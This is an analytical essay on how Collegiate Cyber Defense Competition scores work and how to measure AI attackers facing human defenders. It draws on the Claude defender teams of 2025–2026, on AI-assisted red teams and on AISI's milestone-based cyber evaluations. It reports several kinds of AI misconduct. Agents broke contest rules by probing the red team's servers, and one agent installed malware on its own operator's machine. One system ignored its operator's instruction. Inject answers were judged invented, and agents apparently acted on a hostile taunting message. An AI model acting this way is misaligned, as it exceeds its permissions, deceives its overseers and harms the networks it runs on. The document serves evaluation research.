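By that standard, B deserved to win the example, because its company got 80% of what its managers asked for and A's got only 40%. But any fixed set of weights represents one kind of company. A hospital would probably prefer A, because an outage there can harm patients, while a consultancy that depends on its documents might accept B's outages.

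Weights also give teams a reason to work on whatever earns the most points for their time. Suppose that 13 injects share 5,000 points equally and each takes two person-hours, so each earns about 385 points. Ten services share the other 5,000 over 11 hours of play, so each earns about 45 points an hour. A student with two hours to spare can earn 385 points by finishing an inject or about 91 by restoring one service two hours sooner. If a team loses 50 points for each intrusion, the student would have to prevent eight to match the inject. A sensible captain would assign the student to the inject, unless the broken service is one that others depend on.

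Organisers make this arithmetic harder by keeping some of the values secret, which can also draw teams' attention towards the scores they can see. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) reports that at the 2017 Mid-Atlantic regional, a large screen near the teams' play area showed the service scores as they changed. A team that could see only its service score might well have paid too much attention to services.

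Some organisers avoid the problem by not scoring at all. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, doesn't score its Cyber Europe exercise. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) describes scoring as one of the most troubling parts of such events, because the white team usually decides the method and the blue teams are likely to object. NATO's cyber defence centre does score Locked Shields, and supporters of scoring argue that competition motivates participants.

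I think the supporters are right about student contests, which need a winner. Some point-chasing is also realistic, since working administrators pay attention to whatever their managers measure. A trial of an AI attacker doesn't need a winner among the defenders, though it may still need a score to keep them trying.

Organisers can multiply the parts instead of adding them. In the attack-and-defence contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, a team's score is the flags it captured minus the flags it lost, multiplied by a measure of how often its services were available (*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016)). A team that switches everything off therefore scores nothing, whereas under the Northeast's additive scoring it would keep whatever it earned from written injects, minus any penalties for service-level violations.

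Multiplying the parts of the score still weights them, but the weighting is harder to see. It also has a drawback for a trial, because an attacker who halves a team's uptime also halves everything else the team has earned, while one who quietly copies the customer records may barely change the score.

A designer can at least make the choice of weights visible. The 2019 survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* describes a formula in which a single number between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off between offensive and defensive scores. Anyone can then change that number and see whether the ranking changes.

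### What researchers have found in the scores

Adding the parts would be less of a problem if they all measured much the same ability, because a good team would do well on each and the weights would matter only for close results. At the Mid-Atlantic regional, researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and their partners tested whether the parts do measure the same ability, and got mixed results.

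Buchler and colleagues studied the eight teams, with 64 students, that played on 31 March and 1 April 2017. An observer in each room rated the team every day on 13 statements about its teamwork, and the students filled in a survey about their skills and experience. The researchers compared the ratings and survey answers with the teams' scores for services, injects, incident response and resisting the red team.

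The researchers grouped the parts of the score by the skills associated with high scores on each. Services and injects fell into the same group, where high scores went with what they call system-level skills, such as managing a particular server or reading its logs. Incident response and resisting the red team were each separate from that group, and their skill patterns were nearly opposite. Teams that did well on incident response tended to have system-level skills, while teams that resisted the red team tended to have broader ones, such as configuring the network and leading the team.

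This grouping suggests that adding up incident reports and intrusions combines two rather different abilities. But it compares skills, so it isn't direct evidence that teams with high service scores also had high inject scores.

The researchers also estimated how strongly three features of a team predicted each part of the score. A value of 0.5 means a team one standard deviation above average on the feature would probably score half a standard deviation above average on that part. A standard deviation measures the typical spread between teams. Under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying within the range in brackets.

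| Feature of the team | Services | Injects | Resisting the red team | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and collaboration | 0.65 (−0.21 to 1.54) | 0.74 (−0.04 to 1.53) | −0.52 (−1.51 to 0.45) | 0.29 (−0.82 to 1.38) |
| Years of experience | 0.67 (−0.36 to 1.69) | 0.66 (−0.39 to 1.67) | −0.12 (−1.47 to 1.27) | 0.56 (−0.60 to 1.71) |
| Number of roles the members covered | 0.95 (probably 0.52 to 1.40) | 0.81 (0.00 to 1.61) | −0.29 (−1.61 to 1.02) | 0.06 (−1.31 to 1.42) |

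The paper gives the lower end of the range for roles and services as −0.52. It also reports that fewer than 1% of the model's estimates were at or below zero, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

With eight teams, nearly all the ranges include zero. The safest finding is that teams whose members covered more roles kept their services up better. None of the three features clearly predicted how well a team resisted the red team. That may be because the sample is small, or because intrusions depend partly on which attacker tries which machine at what time. If luck plays a large part, penalties from a few teams are a less reliable way to rate an attacker.

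In an earlier and better-known study of the 2016 event, students wore badges that recorded, by infrared, when they were face to face with a teammate. Teams whose members met less often were usually more successful. *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018), an Army Research Laboratory press release, explains that members of good teams already know their jobs and needn't discuss every detail. Poor teams may also talk more because they are in trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

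The 2018 paper compares the two years and gives a more complicated account of 2016. Teams with less face-to-face contact scored better on services and incident response but worse on injects. Teams also did better on injects when their leader sought agreement, and better on incident response when the leader gave orders. An organiser who moves points from services to injects is therefore probably rewarding a different way of running a team.

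La Fleur, Hoffman and colleagues studied the national final and four regionals in *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*. They found that experience strongly predicted service availability, inject scores and defence against the red team. Practice in simulated environments was also associated with better results on these parts. The 2017 data had shown no link between experience and resisting the red team, but I would give more weight to this broader study.

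If experience raises all three parts, almost any reasonable weighting will put a veteran team above a novice one, and the weights will mainly affect the order of teams of similar strength. In that case, a trial comparing two AI agents should match the defenders on experience. Otherwise the agent that faced the novices would look stronger on every part of the score.

### What a total reveals about the attacker

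A team's total score includes some harm that isn't recorded as an intrusion finding. If students miss an inject because they spent two hours rebuilding a server after an attack, the lost points are part of the harm the attack did. When comparable teams defend the same network under the same weights, and the teams facing one agent finish well below those facing another, the first agent probably did more damage overall.

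The ranking of the teams is much less useful, because it would be the same whether an agent made all ten teams lose exactly 2,000 points each or no points at all.

Even the size of a total can hide opposite results. In this invented example, two comparable teams each face a different agent:

| | Services | Injects | Lost to intrusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team facing agent X | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
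| Team facing agent Y | 2,500 | 3,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

Agent X broke in repeatedly and left the services alone. Agent Y got in rarely, but the services were down half the time. If Y took them down, it may be the more dangerous agent for a company that sells online. If the defenders broke them with a bad firewall rule, Y did very little. The service score and the total are the same in either case.

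An AI agent's total also depends on whether its software keeps running. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, each finalist entered an AI system that worked without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, attributes most of the gap between the finalists to stability. The winner earned 392.8 points over 142.7 hours and the runner-up 219.4. The winner's system stayed active throughout, while the runner-up's did well early and then almost stopped scoring. *SoK* offers only likely explanations for the failures, because the teams chose which records to upload.

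The same could happen in a trial of AI attackers. An agent that breaks into three networks on the first morning and then crashes might get the same score as one that works slowly for two days, though a more reliable version of the first could be much more dangerous. Logs of each agent's commands would help the designers tell a crash from a successful defence.

Publishing the parts next to the total also helps. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a student exercise whose score table has separate columns for services, attacks, injects, users and access. The attackers used planted weaknesses in a fixed order, so every team faced much the same attack and score differences came mainly from the defenders. An AI agent that chooses its own targets may attack one team's database and another's mail server, so even the separate columns would partly reflect its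 choices.

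## What AI entrants did in 2025 and 2026

Between February 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic entered teams of Claude agents as defenders in at least five CCDC events. In the 2026 season, red-team members also used human-directed AI agents to attack student teams. Claude's rank in each event, the result people usually quote, depends on how hard the red team attacked it, what equipment the organisers excused it from and how the event weighted the parts of the score.

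Anthropic described its 2025 entries in a post that August. It does not appear to have published anything similar about 2026, so most of the detail about that year's Western regional comes from the blog of Qweary, who attacked Claude's team there and reports results from an attack system he built. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) also covers the national final. It reprints a New York Times report from the red team's hotel suite in Las Vegas.

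| Event | AI defenders | Rank | Other teams that finished below Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | One team | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 |
| Western regional, March 2025 | One team | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Western qualifier, February 2026 | Two teams | Not published | Not published |
| Western regional, March 2026 | One team of 30–40 agents | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| National final, April 2026 | One team of up to 32 agents | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 |

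Claude beat the largest share of its opponents at the first event, when the red team went easier on it and the field still included teams too weak to reach a regional.

### The 2025 entries

The February 2025 qualifier lasted eight hours. Anthropic calls its entry a preliminary experiment and says the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. Fewer attacks mean fewer penalties and interrupted services, so tenth place probably overstates how well Claude did. But Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which held it back. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect. The March regional had only eight student teams, so a student team that placed tenth would probably have missed it.

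Claude also struggled with the length of the qualifier. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and eight hours of commands and output far exceed that limit. Whenever Claude neared the limit, it wrote a summary of its progress to a file and continued from there. This generally worked, but at the qualifier Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped doing useful work. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand why.

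The March regional was a harder test, with 16 hours of play over two days. The researchers replaced the faulty tool with one that showed Claude roughly what a person would see in a terminal, and they gave agents different jobs, such as hardening the network or responding to incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, staff gave Claude little help in the 2025 contests, usually when it needed to install a program.

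Anthropic says that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. The abstract of a conference talk by Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in the contests, also claims that it fended off the red team (*Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, 2025). If that's right, Claude must have fallen behind on injects or some other part of the score, because five teams still beat it. Anthropic published Claude's rank but not the scores, so outsiders can't check.

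Claude failed completely on one server, which played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. Its text pictures of fish filled Claude's context window. Claude then summarised what it had seen, but the summary left out the original task of logging in, so the next instance started without it. Lucas told Axios that a person would stop the animation with a keystroke. At the same event, attackers took over a router and it then played a long recording at each login. A student, moonpiedumplings, broke out of the recording by hand and then found a program that didn't trigger it.

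Claude did not have to defend security cameras, because Anthropic could not reproduce the human teams' physical setup. moonpiedumplings's notes describe much else that the students had to handle in person. Volunteers playing customers phoned the teams, and answering the phone made up 40% of the marks those volunteers gave. Teams had to notice that someone was interfering with their radios and change frequency, and only one team did. Printers would distract a few people on every team at once. Staff also took away a machine that ran several services. Only four teams recovered from the loss, partly because the red team used the distraction to break in elsewhere.

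Anthropic mentions the cameras only as an example, so Claude may have skipped some of these jobs too. Each one takes a student away from a keyboard. The judges could also question students face to face, as they did when moonpiedumplings gave two presentations. A team that skips such work has more time for its servers but may miss the points, depending on how the organisers treat the missing work.

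The strength of the other teams also matters. moonpiedumplings's team had lost its Windows and Linux leads, had nine active members and learned less than two months beforehand that it had reached the regional, and the student expected to finish last. Stanford came second that year and has finished in the top three at every Western regional since 2019, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*. Claude finished sixth, somewhere between these two kinds of team.

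In other 2025 contests, Claude was fast at simple tasks. In a contest that Airbnb ran for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. That speed should help a defender change dozens of passwords in the first minutes of a CCDC event, but it helps less in the following hours, when the team has to remember what it changed and why.

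### The Western regional of March 2026

Anthropic returned to the Western region in February 2026 with two AI teams at the qualifier. In March, two of its research fellows ran one team of 30 to 40 agents at the regional. The agents received the same scored services and injects as the eight student teams. The organisers excused them from the industrial control panel, the thermal printer and the camera because they could not connect physical devices.

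According to Qweary, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude use, while its own team had no limit. The ranking therefore compared Claude alone against students who could also use Claude, so it doesn't show how Claude would do against unaided students.

Claude's team finished fifth of nine. Qweary writes that Claude's team kept its services up less well than most of the student teams and also lost more points to the red team. At least five student teams must have had better uptime, but only four finished ahead of it overall, so it must have outscored at least one of the five on something else, most likely injects.

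Qweary believes Claude's team answered more injects than all the other teams combined, but he reports that the volunteers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

The first claim is hard to accept. If all nine teams received the same injects and each answer counted once, Claude could have answered more than the eight student teams combined only if those teams averaged fewer than one inject in eight. At the Northeast regional a week earlier, NECCDL reported results for 13 injects, leaving out an exit survey, and the ten student teams completed 115 of a possible 130. Qweary may have counted repeated submissions or overestimated the gap, and he says he is only reporting his belief.

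The second claim is more plausible, though students' answers are often poor too. Average scores on those 13 Northeast injects ranged from 9% to 55%, with a simple average of about 38%. But when a student has tried the task, even a weak answer usually describes something the student did. An invented answer may lead a manager to believe that a server has a backup when it doesn't, which is worse for a company than no answer.

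On the second day, an inject told the teams to print a message. Claude's team lacked the thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one to print a boastful letter to the red team, in which it claimed to have found several backdoors. The red team's reply corrected one of the letter's claims and suggested that Claude look more closely at some of its own services and files.

Soon afterwards, another attacker took down the team's router. When the router came back, the agents began to restore their services, then started shutting services down, apparently to remove intruders they now suspected. They eventually stopped, but recovery took a long time and many services stayed slow.

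Qweary, one of the attackers who sent the message, thinks it caused the shutdowns. He inferred this from the order of events and from what the attackers could see of the team's services, without access to the agents' reasoning. The router failure could have prompted a similar clean-up on its own. Anthropic logged Claude's activity at the event and could probably settle the question, but it hasn't published those records. The incident is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed example of agents acting on a hostile message.

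Humans also make this kind of mistake. At the national final a month later, attackers posing as the organisers' volunteers persuaded one student team to hand over a username and password, according to Qweary. One doubtful hint did unusually large damage at the regional because the agents could act on it across many machines before anybody questioned it.

Claude's agents later broke a rule by scanning and probing the servers from which the red team ran its attacks. Qweary complained, the black team confirmed the problem, and the organisers spoke to the AI team about the rules. Qweary believes no AI team had broken this rule before.

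The national rules call for immediate disqualification. The organisers let Claude's team continue, which was reasonable in an experiment, particularly if the agents had only probed the servers. But a student team that did the same might not have been ranked, so the team's fifth place also reflects the organisers' leniency.

The red team did not attack the nine teams equally. Its lead asked attackers to increase or reduce pressure on particular teams during play, and Qweary could respond almost at once because his agents did much of the work. He had also studied the weaknesses of AI-run defences before the event and planted his decoy account on all of the AI team's machines. In 2025 the same region's attackers told students that they pay more attention to teams that notice them, so a team that prints a taunting letter is likely to attract more of it.

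Claude therefore probably faced lighter attacks than the students in February 2025 and attacks designed partly for it in March 2026. It placed sixth of nine in 2025 and fifth of nine in 2026, but the two events had different networks, different student teams and different amounts of AI on every side, so the change in rank is no evidence either way about whether Claude had improved as a defender.

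### The national final of April 2026

At the national final, Claude's team competed alongside the ten student finalists and came seventh of eleven. The Star reports that it used as many as 32 agents, against eight students on each of the other teams, and that Anthropic's employees gave it little help. The Star concludes that AI systems can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students, which is true of the six teams that beat Claude but not of the four finalists that finished below it.

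The ranks are easier to compare at the final than at the regionals. The final took place online with a simulated water plant, so nobody had to carry cameras or plug in panels. Each blue team also had its own two to four attackers, who rarely attacked other teams because doing so might have disrupted a colleague's work.

The attacks still differed, with two red-team members, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacking Claude's team and four people attacking the student team that Qweary faced. Cowen and Anderson relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, so Claude was both attacking and defending. Two people with many agents might attack more or less effectively than four people with few. The AI budgets and the points each team lost to intrusions are not public for the whole field.

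When the red team set off its malware on every network, only the student team that Qweary faced stayed up. This implies that the services defended by Claude's 32 agents went down, along with those of nine student teams.

Accounts of the final don't name the model that defended. Anthropic had recently restricted a newer model, Claude Mythos, to a few organisations, and has since released others. Seventh place was the result for one setup in April 2026, and may be a poor guide to how a team built from a later model would perform.

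### Agents on the attacking side

No one at these events handed the attack over entirely to an AI system. At the Western regional, Qweary gave his system, Swarnam, a target team, a machine and a goal, then chose how much freedom its agents had. Sometimes the agents tried a default password. At other times they found a route of several steps through a second machine to reach the goal, which surprised experienced attackers on his team.

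The gain in speed came largely from doing several things at once. In an earlier practice event, 8 to 12 red-team members faced 45 blue teams, and Qweary could not keep track of that many networks. With Swarnam, he could plan the last phase of the attack while the agents worked on the current one. He also passed access to teammates and finished attacks that they had started. Dan Borges, a security engineer on the national red team, similarly told The Star that his agents worked through a repetitive task on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage.

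Cowen's agents worked without him for short periods. While he was out buying lunch, one agent noticed a blue team had installed new software. It got into the machine with a password nobody had changed and shared it with the other agents. He and Anderson otherwise kept their agents on narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes. Cowen said the agents are only as good as the people using them.

The mistakes were sometimes basic:

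- One of Borges's agents installed malicious software on his own computer, on the theory that this was a good way to learn what it did.
- At the final, Swarnam ignored an instruction that Qweary had repeated in its prompts, and he noticed only because he was watching the screen.
- Midway through the final's first day, one copy of the system could no longer handle all the information and requests, so he started a second and had the first write its instructions.
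- At the regional, Swarnam's specialised agents could not use the attack tools directly. A coordinating agent had to run their commands for them, one after another, so work that should have happened in parallel formed a queue.

Some models also refused red-team tasks. One Claude session at the regional began refusing all of them. At the final, several attackers ran into refusals, especially over the simulated water plant, and Anthropic's systems flagged Qweary's account overnight for a possible breach of the company's terms. Models refuse to attack some targets more often than others, so a network with a water plant could look better defended than one without.

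Funding for Claude was also uneven. Anthropic first offered the Western red team $100 of Claude use in total. Qweary asked for about $100 per member, and Anthropic raised the amount, though he doesn't give the final figure. At the Northeast regional, ten red-team members spent more than $3,000, or over $300 each. The organisers' closing slides named Claude "Red Team MVP", partly as a joke, and included no figures on what Claude had done.

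AI tools can also leak information to attackers. At the Western regional, a red-team member obtained the credentials for the student teams' Claude accounts and read every conversation from the event. Those conversations probably covered problems the students were trying to hide from the attackers.

At the final, Qweary was almost certainly attacking students from the University of Texas at San Antonio, because his opponents finished sixth, as San Antonio did. The students lost their identity systems, which supports his account of serious damage to the network. The university reports that their captain wanted better network monitoring and tighter firewall rules afterwards. This evidence doesn't show how much the agents contributed, because the university's article never mentions AI and three other experienced people were attacking the same network.

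### Four with the system, four without

The Western regional came closest to a controlled comparison. Of the eight cyber security students who volunteered for the red team, four used Swarnam and four did not. Qweary called the difference immense and said that everyone who used or watched the system agreed, from new students to professionals.

Qweary published no counts and doesn't explain how the students ended up in their groups. If the more confident ones chose the new tool, they might have done better even without it. He also spent much of the first day helping students set it up and learn to use it, so its users had an experienced coach as well as the tool.

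Other things worked against the system. The connection that let Anthropic log the agents' activity failed at first, and the team lost hours as a result. Some students did not know how to redirect misbehaving agents and fell back on less effective methods. Qweary also shared the access he had gained with anyone on the red team who needed it, so even the students without Swarnam probably benefited.

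Exact counts would help only a little, because in groups of four, one unusually good attacker can produce most of the difference between the groups. As an invented example, suppose the four users had filed 12, 3, 3 and 2 findings, and the others 3, 3, 2 and 2. The users' average would be 5, twice the other group's 2.5, but without the student who filed 12 it would drop to about 2.7.

The gain in speed is still believable, since several people at different events reported it, but its size is unknown. Qweary, who built the system himself, suspects that students who attacked by hand learned more than those who used it.

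### Attackers without a human guide

Every published attack on a student team in these events had a person choosing targets, judging results or correcting the agents. No fully autonomous attacker appears to have faced student teams under CCDC scoring.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, placed autonomous agents on both sides of 23 attack-and-defence contests to test whether AI is better at attacking or defending. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on simulated networks, some of them defended by AI agents. The experiments were meant to run without human intervention, but the attacker sometimes stopped during long sessions and waited for instructions. The paper leaves open whether prompting alone can make such agents attack as discreetly as a real intruder.

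Neither study had human defenders who answered injects and tried to keep a company's services running for two days. Such defenders might notice a noisy attacker quickly, or be too busy to notice it at all. The human-guided attacks don't show how an autonomous attacker would do against them either, because a guide catches mistakes, such as malware on the attacker's own machine, that could end an autonomous attack early. A guide also takes breaks and can attend to only a few agents at a time.

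No results from AI entrants in CCDC events have been published since the 2026 season ended with the April final. The Western region normally holds practice events from November to January, before the qualifiers. These practice events run on virtual machines and are open to anyone, so the next AI entrants are most likely to appear there.

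## Choosing measures for an AI attacker facing human defenders

The organisers of a trial have to measure how quickly the AI attacker gets in, how far it goes, how long it stays, what it breaks and whether anybody notices. A CCDC team's total score is designed to grade students, so it mixes these with how well the students wrote their policies and how often they locked themselves out. Most parts of the competition are still worth copying, but only some of them should count towards the attacker's result.

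### What to do with each part

Trials should keep the inherited network as it is. Every team gets the same weaknesses, so differences in the network can't explain why one agent did better than another. A list of the weaknesses the designers planted also helps them interpret a failure. Balassone and colleagues, who set AI agents against each other in 2025, had no such list for their machines. In a few matches where the attack failed, they couldn't tell whether the agent had missed the weakness, bungled the attack, been stopped by a good defence or done nothing.

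Uptime should stay too, mainly as a constraint on the defenders. If an agent never reaches the customer database, that is a good result for a team that kept 97% of its service checks passing, but it means little if the team unplugged the database. Researchers should report the team's uptime with every attack result. They also have to separate outages the agent caused, which are results of the attack, from outages the defenders caused.

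Trials should keep injects as a fixed workload but leave their grades out of the attack result. An attack can make a team miss an inject, but researchers can't reliably tell whether a policy document was late because of the intruder or because the student writing it was slow. They should still publish how many injects each team completed, because a team that finished 3 of 13 had many more hours to hunt for the agent than a team that finished 12.

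Red-team penalties depend on how many findings an attacker files and how the judges group them. Designers can replace these penalties with milestones, which are attack steps they define in advance and verify from logs. A milestone such as copying the customer records is either reached or not, regardless of how many findings are filed about it.

The times and contents of incident reports show when the defenders noticed an intrusion and how much of it they understood. The points a team wins back by writing reports, the cap on penalties and the deductions for staff help add no information about the agent. An agent that took over the Windows domain in the second hour did so whether or not the team had reached its cap or lost points for a rebuild. Researchers should still record the time of every rebuild, because wiping a server can end an agent's access.

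### Access and milestones

**Time to first access** is the time from when the agent may start attacking until it first runs a command or opens a session on a machine in the company's network. Staff confirm the time of access from that machine's own records, and overnight breaks don't count.

Some runs will end without any access, and leaving them out makes the agent look faster than it is. In an invented example of ten 11-hour runs, an agent gets in after 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours and fails four times. The six successes average 3.25 hours. If researchers record each failure as "more than 11 hours", the median of all ten runs is 6.5 hours, which is a fairer measure of the agent's speed.

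**The share of milestones reached** is the number the agent reached divided by the number on the list. This list would suit a company like those in the competition:

| Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run a command on any company machine | That machine's records, matched with the agent's command log |
| Gain administrator rights on one machine | A login or program running with those rights |
| Reach a separate part of the network | A command that ran on a machine there |
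| Control the Windows domain | A change that only a domain administrator can make |
| Read the customer database | The query in the database's log |
| Copy the customer records out | Marker records, planted by staff, on the agent's own machine |
| Keep access after the team changes its passwords | A later session through the agent's own route |
| Alter an order | A comparison with the shop's saved orders |

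Each entry describes a state of the network, so the agent gets credit however it reaches that state. Stopping a service isn't on the list because downtime has its own measure, and counting it twice would favour noisy agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, already measures attacks in much this way. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the chain would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score each attempt by the milestones it reaches.

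In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three full attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. The average share of steps completed doesn't show this difference, so researchers should also report how many runs reached each milestone.

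The results changed quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI's other network at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it could properly attempt the rest. When milestones form a single chain, an agent that fails one can't be tested on those after it. A trial network should have several branches, so that an agent that can't break into the web shop may still reach the domain through a workstation.

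Researchers also need to fix the agent's token budget before they compare shares. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit. An agent with twice the budget might well reach another milestone without being any more skilful.

**The time access is held** runs from the same confirmed moment as first access until the agent's last way into the network stops working. The end is harder to observe than the start. Students might delete a malicious program at 12:30 and report the intruder removed, while a password the agent stole at 11:00 keeps working until somebody changes it at 14:00. The agent would have held access for three hours, twice as long as the students believed.

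Staff can find when the agent actually lost access by trying a harmless login through each route in its log every 15 minutes. Those logins leave traces that might alert the defenders, so some designers may prefer to estimate that time afterwards from password changes and deleted files, which is less exact. If the agent still has access when play stops, staff can record only a minimum duration.

Hours of access can mislead on their own, because an agent that gets in early has longer to stay. If one agent enters after an hour and the defenders remove it five hours later, it has held access longer than an agent that enters after nine hours and is still there at the end. Researchers should also record how access ended, since the team may have found the agent, wiped the machine without finding it, or done nothing while the agent crashed.

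### Whether the defenders noticed

**The share of intrusions detected and correctly described** depends on how intrusions are counted. A workable rule is to count one intrusion for each machine on which the agent gained confirmed access. At the 2026 national final, Qweary's agents logged 44 ways back into 13 machines, which would count as 13 intrusions.

A team has detected an intrusion if, during play, it names the machine and a genuine sign of the agent. It has correctly described the intrusion if its report also identifies the account and method the agent used and gives a time within, for example, 30 minutes of the real one. If an agent gets into 20 machines and the defenders detect 12 of the intrusions and correctly describe 9, their rates are 60% and 45%. A team that finds only a decoy account has detected the intrusion but not correctly described it.

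Some live exercises already separate detecting an attack from explaining it. Garside, writing on the software company Elastic's website, reports that in Defence Cyber Marvel, which brings together the UK and partner countries, the white team's score includes attack detection and incident reporting as well as availability and system restoration.

The competition's reporting rules would distort the count of detections in a trial because the risk of losing points discourages some reports. A full report also takes so long to write that its submission time is a poor guide to when defenders noticed the intrusion. Defenders in a trial could instead send a one-line notice as soon as they suspect a machine has been compromised, with no penalty for a wrong one, and write the report later. The time to detection would then run from the agent's access to the notice.

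If false alarms carry no penalty, a team could flag every machine in the first hour and score 100% for detection. Researchers should therefore publish the false alarms too. If the team above sent 17 notices and 5 matched no intrusion, about 71% of its notices were right.

Any detection figure depends on both the agent and the defenders. It can be low because the agent was quiet or because the team was distracted, which is another reason to give every team the same injects.

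### Who caused the outage

Services often fail for reasons unrelated to an intruder, and Balassone and colleagues' contests are good evidence of this. Their agents, all Claude Sonnet 4, played 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines, and each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. The defender started with full control of its machine, while the attacker had only its target's address.

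Across 46 entries, one for each team in each match, the defending agent repaired at least one weakness in 54.3% and the attacking agent got in 28.3% of the time, so defence looked clearly easier. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping their services fully available, and to 15.2% when it also required that the opponent had never got in.

Neither of the lower figures differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, and Balassone and colleagues describe the two sides as being near parity. That claim is a little stronger than 46 entries can support, because the gap between the attackers' rate and the 23.9% could plausibly be anything from 13.6 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 in the attackers'. The strictest figure also credits defenders whenever the opposing agent failed by itself. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches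 weren't fully autonomous.

The paper lists the result of every match, which makes it possible to count how often a machine lost availability points with and without an intruder:

| | Lost some availability | Kept full availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent got in | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Opponent did not get in | 15 | 18 | 33 |

About 46% of the machines with an intruder lost availability, compared with 45% of those without one, so uptime would have been almost useless for judging the attacking agents.

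The researchers often saw defending agents lose availability by changing settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login. That probably explains many of the 15 cases without an intruder, but on five of those machines the defending agent had not repaired anything. Those outages could have come from the agent's other changes, a failed attack that crashed the service, or a fault in the platform. The attacking agents were told not to knock services offline, so a less restrained attacker would probably have caused more of the losses.

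**Attributed downtime** is the downtime that researchers can trace to the attacker. In an invented example, the scoring engine checks each of a team's ten services every five minutes for 11 hours, making 1,320 checks. The team fails 40, so its uptime is 97.0%.

At 13:02 a student tightens a firewall rule, and five services stop responding to the scoring engine until the student corrects the rule at 13:27. Each service misses five checks, for a total of 25. At 14:31 the agent stops the database, which also takes down the web shop and the booking system. The three services miss 15 checks in total before the team restores them at 14:56. Attributed downtime is 15 checks × 5 minutes = 75 service-minutes, or 1.1% of all checks. Attributing all 40 missed checks to the agent would overstate its damage by a factor of about 2.7.

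The times make this case look obvious, but researchers can test the explanation in several ways:

- A change log records every command that the defenders, the agent and the staff ran, with all clocks set to the same time. Software should collect it, since busy defenders will forget to write things down. In the Northeast, teams can ask after the event for a summary of the times when the black team had to step in, according to the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League. A trial needs that record for every team.
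- An unattacked copy of the network lets researchers repeat the student's firewall change where the agent can't reach. If the same five services fail there, the rule is enough to explain the 25 missed checks. If they keep working, something else on the live network contributed.
- A period without attack shows how often the defenders break things by themselves. If the team worked for two hours before the agent started and failed 4 of 240 checks, it would fail about 22 of 1,320 at the same rate, close to the 25 in the log. This is only a rough guide, because defenders change more settings at the start and again when they come under attack.

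The change log needs separate entries for actions taken by security software. Prinos and Brush (2026) point out in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that leading commercial products for protecting individual machines now include AI components that act alongside the rules staff have set, and increasingly in place of them. Such a product could shut down a program that the web shop needs without a command from either the students or the agent.

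An outage is harder to attribute when the agent provokes the defender's mistake. The student may have tightened the firewall because the agent had just scanned those five services. The company loses the same sales either way, and an attacker who can frighten defenders into cutting off customers is dangerous. But a nervous team could make a clumsy agent look destructive. Researchers can list the 15 checks as direct and the 25 as provoked, showing that the total lies between 15 and 40 depending on the definition. If the agent deliberately provoked the team into blocking customers, the outage should count as direct.

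Some outages still won't have a clear cause, and researchers should report them as unattributed. Dividing them among causes in proportion to the attributed outages would add false precision.

### Tests without human defenders

When nobody is defending, as in AISI's tests, researchers can run the same network ten times, give every model the same budget and check each step exactly. A trial with human defenders will have fewer runs and noisier results, so including them has to add enough to make up for that loss.

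AISI said in April that its networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It repeated the point in a later post on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. AISI already knew about this gap. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons AISI moved from puzzle contests to building its own networks.

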